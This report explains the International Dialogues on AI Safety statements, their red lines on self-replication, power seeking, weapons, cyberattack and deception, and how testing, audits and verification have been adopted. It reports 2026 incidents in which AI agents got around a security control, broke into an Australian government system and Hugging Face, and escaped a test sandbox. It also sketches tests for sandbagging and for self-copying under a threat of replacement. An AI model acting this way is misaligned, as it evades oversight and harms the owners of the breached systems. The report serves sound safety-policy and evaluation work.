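# Evaluation and verification proposals of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and who adopted them

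## The five dialogues and what their statements ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West discuss catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement on how to prevent them. The first took place in October 2023 and the fifth in April 2026. Among other things, the signatories want AI developers to prove that a powerful system is safe before they release it, and outsiders to check the proof. They also want methods for one state to verify another's claims about its AI.

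Some parts of the testing and audit proposals now exist in company practice and others in law, but verification between states does not appear to exist anywhere. Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing describe it, or the talks that would have to come first, as work still to be done. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong urges scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checks could run without exposing a developer's secrets. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on cooperation between China and the United States, Xiao (2026) notes that the two governments last held official talks on AI in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart them, but the new talks had not begun when the article appeared in early September. Governments that have yet to resume talks are unlikely to be inspecting each other's models, though a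 secret arrangement would leave no public trace.

### Founders, organiser and meetings

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the dialogues in Beijing and later won a Nobel Prize.

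The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the series. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the dialogues' page on the website of the non-profit FAR.AI. In its early days, the Forum was a project of FAR.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The model for such meetings is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema, makes this comparison. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the magazine's praise for that meeting's results is not independent.

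The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and IDAIS calls this meeting "Oxford". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates it to 18–20 October 2023. The scientists published their statement on 31 October, just before governments gathered for the first AI Safety Summit.

The Safe AI Forum partnered with the Beijing Academy of AI for the Beijing meeting on 10–11 March 2024, and with the Berggruen Institute for the Venice meeting on 5–8 September 2024. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were the local hosts of the Shanghai meeting on 22–25 July 2025, which ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main public AI event, opened in the same city. The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's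 *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host.

### Who signed, and what a signature commits them to

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories to the Oxford statement. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is Russell's research group at Berkeley and was a partner in the meeting. Most of the signatories were university scientists, and academics have remained the core of every list since.

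The later lists also include people from the companies the proposals would regulate. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, signed in Venice. For Shanghai, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) mentions Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, also signed.

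A few signatories hold or have held public office. Those who signed in Venice include Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator; Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI safety institute; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, has signed more than one of the statements.

The signatories all appear under their own names, most with their posts listed. No company, institute or government is a party to the statements, and they bind nobody. Zhang Peng's signature does not oblige Zhipu AI to register a model, nor does Ong Chen Hui's oblige Singapore to audit one. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, files the Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted", which can mislead because scientists issued them and no legislature voted on them.

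### Four terms, with an aircraft as the example

The statements repeatedly use four words that are easy to confuse. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new type of airliner.

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it misleads the people who supervise it. When they deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, this is called red teaming.

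A *safety case* is an argument, with its supporting evidence, that a particular system is fit for a particular use. Test results alone are not enough to show that an airliner is fit to carry passengers. Someone has to argue from the results to that conclusion, and explain which failures the tests did not cover and why these are tolerable. A safety case for carrying passengers would not cover using the same plane to fight forest fires.

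The manufacturer wrote the argument and wants to sell aircraft, so outside inspectors carry out an *independent audit*. They go into the factory, question the staff and compare the records with what they find on the shop floor.

Now the airliner is to land in a country whose government trusts neither the manufacturer nor the inspectors from the manufacturer's home state. *Verification* is whatever lets that government establish that the safety claim is true without trusting whoever makes it. An audit can serve as verification, provided the doubting side trusts the auditor. The statements also use the term *safety assurance*, which covers everything that justifies confidence in a system, including monitoring after release.

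The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. First, engineers know fairly well which tests predict a crash, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice statement, acknowledges that testing yields only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". Second, a foreign inspector can examine an aircraft without gaining a copy of it, but anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, can copy the whole product. Dong therefore asks for checks that keep the weights hidden.

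### From Oxford to Shanghai

The Oxford statement contains most of the proposals that followed. It recommended mandatory registration for models above a capability threshold, independent third-party audits of frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced models), and "red lines", things an AI system must never do, with immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one. It also called for developers to satisfy regulators that a system would not cross those lines before deploying it, and also during training for the most advanced models.

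The English and Chinese versions that CHAI published differ on this last point. The English says developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. The Chinese says they must prove this, in order to obtain the regulator's approval. The Chinese text reads like a licensing scheme, while the English could describe a looser arrangement in which a developer reports to an authority that has no formal power to refuse approval.

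The Beijing meeting supplied the list of red lines that Oxford lacked. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, the undue pursuit of power, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about any of these.

The table compares the three statements that account for most of the debate about IDAIS. Its Shanghai column is based on the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, so it may omit points that the statement includes.

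| Demand | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red teaming and automated evaluation with human oversight; developers carry the burden of showing that no red line will be crossed | Regular tests for worrying capabilities, which states should mandate; stricter checks above "early-warning thresholds" | Rigorous evaluations and red teaming for advanced models, as a duty of developers |
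| Safety case | Not by that name; proof may come from experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematics | A high-confidence safety case before deployment of any model above set thresholds | Not named in the summary, which speaks of "safety assurance" with monitoring before and after deployment |
| Registration | National registers of models and training runs above thresholds of computing power or capability | Model registration as one of several emergency-preparedness measures | Not in the summary |
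| Audit | An international audit of each country's rules | Independent audits of developers before deployment, with access to staff, systems and records | Not in the summary |
| Verification | No separate proposal | Publicly and philanthropically funded research into ways of checking claims by developers and, later, states | Red lines that are "global" and "verifiable" |
| International body | Multilateral institutions with powers of enforcement | A body that brings national AI safety authorities together and secures minimum measures | A body to coordinate standards and verification |

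The red lines in the Beijing statement specify outcomes that must not happen but leave developers to choose how to prove that they won't. The signatories recognized this gap and called in the same statement for methods to "operationalize" the lines, that is, to turn each into something a tester can measure.

The participants in Venice tried to fill that gap with procedures. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported that they focused on enforcing the red lines they had drawn in Beijing. The resulting statement calls for developers to submit safety cases to a national authority, for auditors to have access to developers' records, and for capability thresholds to determine how much scrutiny a model receives. None of this was wholly new, since audits and registration date from the Oxford dialogue, but the Venice statement spells them out and connects them.

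The proposed audits also changed between the Beijing and Venice statements. In Beijing, the signatories wanted international auditors to examine national regulations, and wanted access to world markets to depend on the result. In Venice, they wanted auditors to examine companies, so a country could meet all of the Venice audit proposals without anyone from abroad reviewing its laws.

The Venice signatories worded some proposals more firmly than others. States "should mandate" regular testing and "could require" independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. The signatories were more cautious still about checks between states, which verification methods "may" allow "in the future". They asked for research money immediately, through a series of global funds that would grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. In Oxford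 and Beijing they had proposed a figure for safety spending, one third of developers' AI research budgets. The absence of verification between states in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that governments rejected the Venice proposal. They would have rejected it if they had also declined to fund the research into verification.

In Shanghai, the signatories went further and asked for verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate the checking. The summary does not describe how the checking would be done.

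Concordia AI observes that the earlier statements placed the danger largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai statement says that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' control. Concordia AI judges that much of the rest repeats the earlier statements. The claim about present systems covers only what they can do and are inclined to do, and the same document still treats an AI's escape from human control as a risk from future systems. But if the behaviour exists today, evaluators can look for it in models that people are using, and developers can no longer object that the tests are premature.

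The third Shanghai demand, for research into systems that are safe by design, has no counterpart in the rows above. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* wrongly describes the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control. The Oxford signatories had asked for "sufficient human control" almost two years earlier, in 2023.

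### London: attackers who use AI

While the Shanghai signatories worried about systems that deceive their makers, the London statement addresses people who use AI to attack others, first through computer networks and then through biology. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in both languages.

Its central forecast gives a timeframe, which is rare in this series. The signatories wrote that, on current trends, groups or individuals with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They expected some damage regardless, but thought urgent action could still keep it below the scale of a whole society. They saw the same pattern for biological misuse, on a slower timeline.

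The proposals on testing are more concrete than before. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that crosses a threshold would be tested before deployment, and its wider release would wait while defenders with early access fix the weaknesses it can exploit. The signatories consider such delays especially important for open-weight models, which no one can recall once they have been downloaded. They want these measures in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but do not specify who would conclude the compact or what would happen to a party that broke it.

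In biology, they propose graded oversight modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Authorities would get early access to models that might offer serious "uplift", meaning help that lets a person do more harm than they could without the model. The stated purpose is to avoid leaving important judgements to developers alone.

For both kinds of misuse, the signatories call on the leading AI jurisdictions, naming the United States and China first, to build the capacity to evaluate advanced models. The English text calls this capacity "domestic", while the Chinese text uses 自主, which is closer to "self-reliant" and suggests that a country should not depend on foreign testers. Under either wording, each state would do its own testing. That would work well enough for a model that a company sells abroad, because the importing state can test the product. But a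 state could not test a model that a developer in another country keeps for internal use, which is where verification between states would matter most.

The London text omits safety cases, audits of developers and checks between states. It calls for states to cooperate on other matters, such as sharing information about threats and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. These omissions are not good evidence of a retreat, because the signatories describe their cyber measures as "necessary but not sufficient" and were writing about an emergency they expected within months, too soon for a research programme on verification to help.

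### Four grades of uptake

Whether somebody "adopted" one of these proposals depends on what counts as adoption. Accounts of AI governance often fail to distinguish speeches in favour of testing from actual tests, so this report uses four grades of adoption.

A proposal is *stated* when a government, institute or company endorses it in a text. For example, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference issued in July 2025, calls for shared platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety tests. Concordia AI points out that the plan did not come directly from China's central government and that no public body is responsible for carrying it out.

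A proposal is *promised* when a named actor commits to carrying it out. By the same month, 22 companies had joined a set of Chinese voluntary commitments that include safety testing. The commitments' website briefly summarizes how companies implement them, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any one company does.

*Required* means that a measure is mandatory under a law or binding regulation. The European Union's AI Act qualifies where it obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A bill that a parliament has debated but not passed counts only as *stated*.

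A proposal is *applied* when someone has carried it out on an identifiable model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the testing proposal in 2025, when it evaluated 18 advanced models against its own red lines and early-warning indicators. Concordia AI, which reports the evaluation, co-wrote the framework it was based on.

The grades need not come in order. A company may test its models for years in a country that has no law on the matter, and a law may exist before anyone has shown publicly how any developer complied with it. In London, the signatories in effect asked governments to turn *promised* into *required*, but that change alone would not result in any *applied* tests.

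Each grade applies to one demand and one actor. The Shanghai laboratory's 18 evaluations count as applied testing, but not as an applied safety case or as the proof before release that the Beijing signatories wanted from developers. An evaluation report on a model is not an argument that its developer has submitted to an authority. The grades also don't show where an idea came from. The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue and uses the vocabulary of red lines, so a connection to IDAIS is plausible, but its tests would earn the same grade without one.

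## Red lines and early-warning thresholds

The Beijing signatories offered their red lines as "an international coordination mechanism". Developers in different countries can coordinate on a rule only if they interpret it the same way, so the exact wording matters. The signatories wrote five lines, called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later dialogues. The table pairs the wording in IDAIS's statement with examples of what a tester could measure. The statement itself doesn't prescribe any measurements.

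| Red line | Wording | What a tester could measure | Difficult words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | A system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | How many of the steps towards a working copy, or a better successor, the system completes with nobody helping | "explicit", "assistance" |
| Power seeking | No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Accounts, permissions, money and computing power that the system acquires beyond what its task needs | "unduly" |
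| Weapons | No AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much better people do with the model than similar people do without it | "substantially" |
| Cyberattack | A system should not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How many realistic practice networks the system breaks into unaided, and what damage it could do there | "serious", "equivalent" |
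| Deception | A system should not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | The gap between what evaluators conclude about the system and what it does when it has no sign that anyone is testing it | "consistently" |

The signatories' first red line covers an AI system that makes exact copies of itself or creates new AI systems with similar or greater abilities.

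### "Unduly", "substantially" and "consistently"

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, may have good reason to acquire things. An agent told to run an online shop, for example, will need a bank account and a supplier. A tester could replace "unduly" with a rule, for instance that the agent must not take any resource that its operator did not grant and its task did not need. Compliance with this rule is measurable, but an agent whose operator grants everything it asks for could gain a great deal of influence without breaking it.

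As a test of "substantially", suppose that 10 out of 100 biology students produce a workable plan for a pathogen with an ordinary internet connection, and 14 out of 100 do so with the model's help. That is an increase of 40 per cent, or four percentage points, and with groups this small it could be chance. A larger trial would show whether the effect is real, but whether it is substantial depends on how much extra risk of an epidemic people will accept. The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group may use. If those students have last year's model, each new release will seem to add little, even when the models together have added a lot.

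"Consistently" is also hard to test, because the better a system is at deceiving its evaluators, the cleaner its record will be. Testers can partly address this by giving the model a reason to look weak. They might let it discover that a high score will lead to its withdrawal, then compare its results with those of an earlier run. A sudden drop suggests deception. If the score stays level, either the model is honest or it recognised the test. The fifth line also depends on the other four. For example, testers can't judge whether a system is hiding its ability to seek power unduly until someone has defined "unduly".

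When Noema published the Venice statement, it summarised the five red lines in brackets and omitted these three words. Its version covers systems that can "seek power or deceive their creators". A model that could deceive its developer only once would cross the line under Noema's wording but not under the Beijing wording.

### Capability and behaviour

Three of the red lines concern a system's capabilities, the one on power seeking concerns its behaviour, and the one on weapons concerns what people can do with its help. The World Economic Forum (2025), citing the Beijing statement, draws a similar distinction between harmful human uses of AI and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

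Capability is easier to test than behaviour. To test capability, an evaluator instructs the model to attempt a prohibited action in a closed environment and observes how far it gets. Testing behaviour takes longer because the evaluator has to observe what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, in enough different situations to draw a reliable conclusion.

Red lines on capability are harder for developers to accept. A model that can find vulnerabilities in a bank's software in order to fix them has most of the skill it would need to steal from the bank, so a strict reading of the cyberattack line would ban many tools that defenders want. Developers therefore prefer a looser reading, in which a system is not "able" to do something if its safeguards prevent it. The text gives this reading some support because the signatories wrote "AI system" rather than "model". Under the looser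 reading, testers must also attack the safeguards as a determined user would.

### From wording to pass mark

Copying, the first half of the first red line, makes a good worked example because whether a copy runs is a yes-or-no question. The test below is invented, and evaluators could reasonably choose differently at every step.

To test for self-copying, a tester first has to define a copy, approval and assistance. A copy could count as made when the model's weights run on a machine that nobody assigned to it and the running model answers questions as the original does. "Without approval" could mean that no person agreed to that copy, and "without assistance" that no person carried out or suggested any of the steps. The signatories joined the two with "and", so on a literal reading a system may copy itself only when people both approve and help. An agent that waits for permission and then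 copies itself without help would still show the forbidden ability.

The tester builds a network with no connection to the outside world. One machine holds the agent's weights behind ordinary access controls, while others sit idle or can be rented for a small fee. The agent gets the tools and budget it would have in normal use. In half the runs, the tester orders it to copy itself, which measures whether it can. In the other half, the agent is working on an unrelated task when it finds a message saying that a newer model will replace it that night. These runs measure what it does without an order to copy itself.

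The tester then scores each run by stages: finding the weights, gaining access to them, securing a machine, transferring the files, starting the copy and checking that it works.

Because the line allows no exceptions, the obvious pass mark is zero complete copies, but the strength of that result depends on the number of runs. If the chance of success in any one run is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on *p*, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the tester can therefore say that *p* is probably below 1 per cent. If customers start a million similar sessions a day, a 1 per cent rate would still mean 10,000 copies a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and the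 second assumption fails if the model recognises the test.

Even if a model never crosses the red line in as many test runs as are practical, that is only weak evidence that it can't. Partial scores are more informative, because a model that completes five of the six stages, or all six after a single hint, has not crossed the line but is clearly near it.

### What Venice added

The Venice signatories called for early-warning thresholds, which IDAIS defines as levels of capability indicating that a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Models below these thresholds need only limited testing, and stricter checks begin above them. Concordia AI had already cited the five Beijing red lines and asked for continuous testing for early-warning indicators at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four months before Venice.

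In practice, early-warning thresholds provide much of the protection that people expect from red lines. By the time a model fails a red-line test, its developer already has a model that was never supposed to exist. An early-warning test gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards or stop training before that happens. But somebody must decide how early the warning should come. If the threshold is too low, every new model triggers it and people stop paying attention.

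The Venice signatories admitted that scientists still had to agree on the red lines. According to the ITU, a year later, in 2025, Zhang Ya-Qin called for investment in research to define them, and Brian Tse proposed an international effort to do so. Both had signed IDAIS statements.

### Hard case: AI that does the research

In some laboratories, AI systems now do much of the research, including work on the next generation of models, while people supervise. The first red line does not forbid this as long as people approve the work and contribute to it. A researcher who chooses the question, reads the results and decides which model to train does both.

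The case becomes harder to judge as the human does less. Suppose the researcher only approves a training run that the AI has designed and will carry out. The researcher is barely assisting, so a literal reader would say that the laboratory's system has crossed the line. It also becomes less clear whether the approval is "explicit", since one signature might cover a single experiment or a month of experiments that nobody has listed in advance.

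The Chinese developer Zhipu AI may be a real example. It wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on the Chinese debate (jacquesthibs, 2026). If "fully" means that no person takes part in improving the model, Zhipu is aiming for something that the Beijing statement rules out, even if the company approves every step. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed that statement. The phrase could also mean something far more modest, such as a model that writes its own practice problems, and it describes a goal rather than an existing system.

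Many people would call supervised AI research acceptable and unsupervised self-improvement unacceptable. The first red line distinguishes them only in extreme cases. A tester could look for the boundary between them by removing the human contributions one at a time and measuring how much progress remains.

### Hard case: the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation. According to the Chinese state broadcaster, in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an OpenAI agent was collecting health data in June when a security control blocked it. The agent found a way around it, entered an Australian government system, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI later apologised. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in July, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke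 into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It also reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

On a literal reading, the incidents alone do not establish that these agents crossed the cyberattack line. The agents acted autonomously, and entering a system without permission is an attack in the ordinary sense. But the line only covers attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and none of these accounts includes a figure for the damage. The World Economic Forum gives breaking into computer systems as an example of behaviour that AI must never engage in, with no minimum loss. Under that wording, the Australian and Hugging Face intrusions are clear violations.

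The Beijing red line, however, concerns what a system can do. An agent that can get into a government server could perhaps do serious damage there, whether or not it did so this time. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that the systems have passed any sensible early-warning threshold for cyberattack. To show that they had also crossed the red line, an evaluator would have to reproduce the intrusion in a closed environment and see how much harm the agent could cause.

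The case for a breach of the power-seeking line is stronger. An agent that finds another way in after a security control stops it has gained access that someone specifically refused it, and it is hard to read "unduly" in a way that excludes this. One could object that the agent wanted the data, not the power. The signatories wrote "take actions *to* unduly increase", which may imply a purpose, and an AI agent's purpose is much harder to establish than its actions.

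No agent in these accounts copied itself or helped with weapons. The agents also do not seem to have crossed the red line on deception, since a few episodes of evading control do not amount to consistently misleading their designers.

### Thresholds promised in Seoul

Governments and companies first committed to thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that twenty-seven states and the European Union agreed to work together to identify the points at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards.

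Sixteen companies initially signed a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, the only developer from mainland China among them. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

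This counts as *promised*. Zhipu and its American competitors signed the same text, which is more than the dialogues had obtained, since only individuals sign IDAIS statements. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and a risk that crosses one becomes acceptable again once the company has reduced it, whereas the Beijing lines are things that no AI system should be able to do.

More than a year after the summit, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Individual companies' frameworks also have gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework zero per cent for justifying the risks it leaves out, because the developer gave no reason for excluding manipulation or loss of control. The Beijing red lines on replication, power seeking and deception concern loss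 of control. The same framework scored zero for open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers not yet listed, so its developer had no stated way to find risks it had missed.

### The Shanghai framework and its 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than most in turning red lines into tests. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which provided the guiding principle for the laboratory's later tests, proposed a "Yellow Line" of early-warning thresholds before the red line. This proposal closely follows the Venice statement, including the rule that models below the thresholds need only basic testing while those above need more rigorous assurance.

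The laboratory and Concordia AI then wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It breaks each danger into three parts: the environment where people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. In a cyberattack, these might be a model with internet access, a criminal user, and skill at exploiting faulty software. This helps distinguish capability from safeguards, because the same skill poses less risk in a model without internet access.

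Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to the 18 models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion. The two lines create three zones. Models in the green zone can go into routine use with continuous monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

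All the models fell into the green and yellow zones. This is reassuring only if the red lines were in the right place, and the laboratory helped write the framework it was testing against. An outsider using stricter lines could reach a different result from the same data. The scheme still improves on the Beijing statement because it attaches an action to each result before anyone knows the result.

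The seven areas cover four of the five Beijing lines. The fifth, power seeking, has no area of its own, perhaps because the word "unduly" in that line is so hard to test. Persuasion and collusion have no counterpart among the Beijing lines. A later edition, version 1.5, covers fewer areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biological or chemical risks, so it has nothing on the weapons line. It dates from February 2026, too early to cover the models behind that summer's intrusions.

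The Chinese government has moved more slowly towards measurable lines. The Straits Times reports that the safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added a principle of "preventing loss of control". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a third edition, released in September 2026, revised the classification of risks. The warnings about replication and power-seeking closely resemble the first two Beijing lines, but they don't set a threshold that a model can fail, so this counts as *stated*.

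### When a crossed line leads to a restricted release

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, where the highest grade is "Critical". In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that grade for cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities.

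In a sense this is a success for thresholds, because OpenAI had set one in advance, admitted that a commercially valuable model had crossed it, and then withheld some of the model's capabilities. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes red lines in company policies as the level of risk at which a developer can no longer scale or deploy a system, and adds that OpenAI's framework can be said to contain such lines. But by that definition the Critical grade did not function as a red line in 2026, because OpenAI deployed the system.

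OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that the rubric also allows red lines on narrower decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights. A company could have a firm line against giving the public unrestricted access to a Critical model, and OpenAI kept to such a line. The Seoul commitments also support this defence, since they allow a company to proceed once it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The IDAIS signatories moved towards this position in London, since their proposal to give defenders early access makes little sense if no model with dangerous cyber skills is allowed to exist.

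The Shanghai scheme distinguishes early-warning thresholds from red lines most clearly. It requires controlled deployment in the yellow zone and suspension in the red zone. By that standard, OpenAI's highest grade worked as an early-warning threshold. A threshold becomes a red line when some test result would make the developer stop, even if stopping was expensive and its safeguards seemed to be working. A company that cannot name such a result has a policy for managing dangerous models but no red line.

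Anthropic had made a promise of that kind, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for Anthropic's retreat, which is that if only the more careful developer stops, the less careful one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But a developer that keeps to a red line only when its competitors are far behind is likely to abandon it when the race is closest. The Beijing signatories had proposed their red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, with regulators to enforce them. Anthropic's retreat suggests that they were right about the need for coordination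 and enforcement, since the company made its promise alone and then decided that it could not keep it. The retreat also clearly sets back uptake, because *promised* is the highest grade that a voluntary pause can reach before someone carries it out.

### The Global Call and the growing list

In September 2025, just before world leaders met at the United Nations General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and CHAI led the campaign. Bengio and Russell, two IDAIS founders, supported it, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa mentioned it in her remarks at the assembly.

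The Call demanded red lines from governments, but agreement on their content is not yet close. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on discussions in Athens, lists seven areas for possible lines, including large-scale manipulation and children's safety, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons, and human rights. The report states that its specific lines do not represent full consensus among the participants.

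This list covers much more than Beijing's. Several of its areas concern what governments and companies do with AI, and some governments already develop autonomous weapons. States are more likely to agree on a shorter list of outcomes that none of them wants, such as an AI that copies itself beyond anyone's control, but such a list leaves out harms that people are already suffering.

China and the United States had agreed by early October 2026 to discuss AI risks again in November and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents, according to CCTV News. The channel will need some shared idea of what counts as an incident, but neither measure is a red line.

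### Can a fixed line last?

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) objects to red lines defined case by case, because each new phrasing or context needs another rule, and people discover that a rule is missing only after something has gone wrong. The Beijing red lines partly avoid this problem by naming broad outcomes, but the tests for them still have it, since a model that fails to copy itself in one closed network might succeed in another. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* proposes drawing lines around the patterns of reasoning that produce dangerous outputs. That would help if evaluators could observe the reasoning reliably, but deceptive systems are the most likely to display misleading reasoning.

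Liu Chong argues that AI develops too fast for anyone to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, so China and the United States should not begin with abstract red lines. Instead, they should first agree on a common language for describing the risk, and build a dynamic system in which the response changes as the risk does. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Choi Heon-gyu describes his argument in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report from September 2026.

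The history of AI testing gives his view some support. A test that seems demanding one year can become routine the next, so if a threshold were tied to a particular score, either every model would soon cross it or it would measure nothing useful. Even the red line on self-improvement, which seemed straightforward in March 2024, has become difficult to apply now that AI systems do so much of the research.

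Defenders of red lines can reply that Liu's objection applies to thresholds and tests, and that the lines themselves can stay. Most countries forbid drunk driving, and many have lowered the alcohol limit and changed how police test for it without abandoning the ban as too abstract. Similarly, "no AI system may copy itself without human approval" can remain in force while evaluators replace the test and move the early-warning threshold. The Venice statement allows for this because it separates the thresholds from the lines, and the Beijing signatories expected to revise even their list of red lines. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* makes a related case for treating advanced AI like other high-risk technologies, with strict thresholds as part of a thorough risk assessment.

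Liu's own proposal needs something similar. Choi reports that Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training as the risk grows. An agreed stopping point is effectively a red line, even if the parties can revise it.

The remaining disagreement is over who may move the threshold, and when. Under a dynamic system, a government or company that is about to cross a limit has an incentive to argue that circumstances have changed. Anthropic's revised policy shows how strong that incentive can be even without a foreign rival involved. Liu could answer that rigid limits do no better, because states abandon them or never sign them. One compromise would let the parties revise the tests at fixed intervals but forbid changes while a model is being evaluated.

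The negotiators will also have to make sure that they mean the same thing by "red lines". Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, supports red lines in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, but hers would limit how intensely states compete, including how far they go in cutting off each other's supply chains. An American official who agreed to these would accept a constraint on export controls but none on what an AI system may do.

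## Testing before release and the developer's burden of proof

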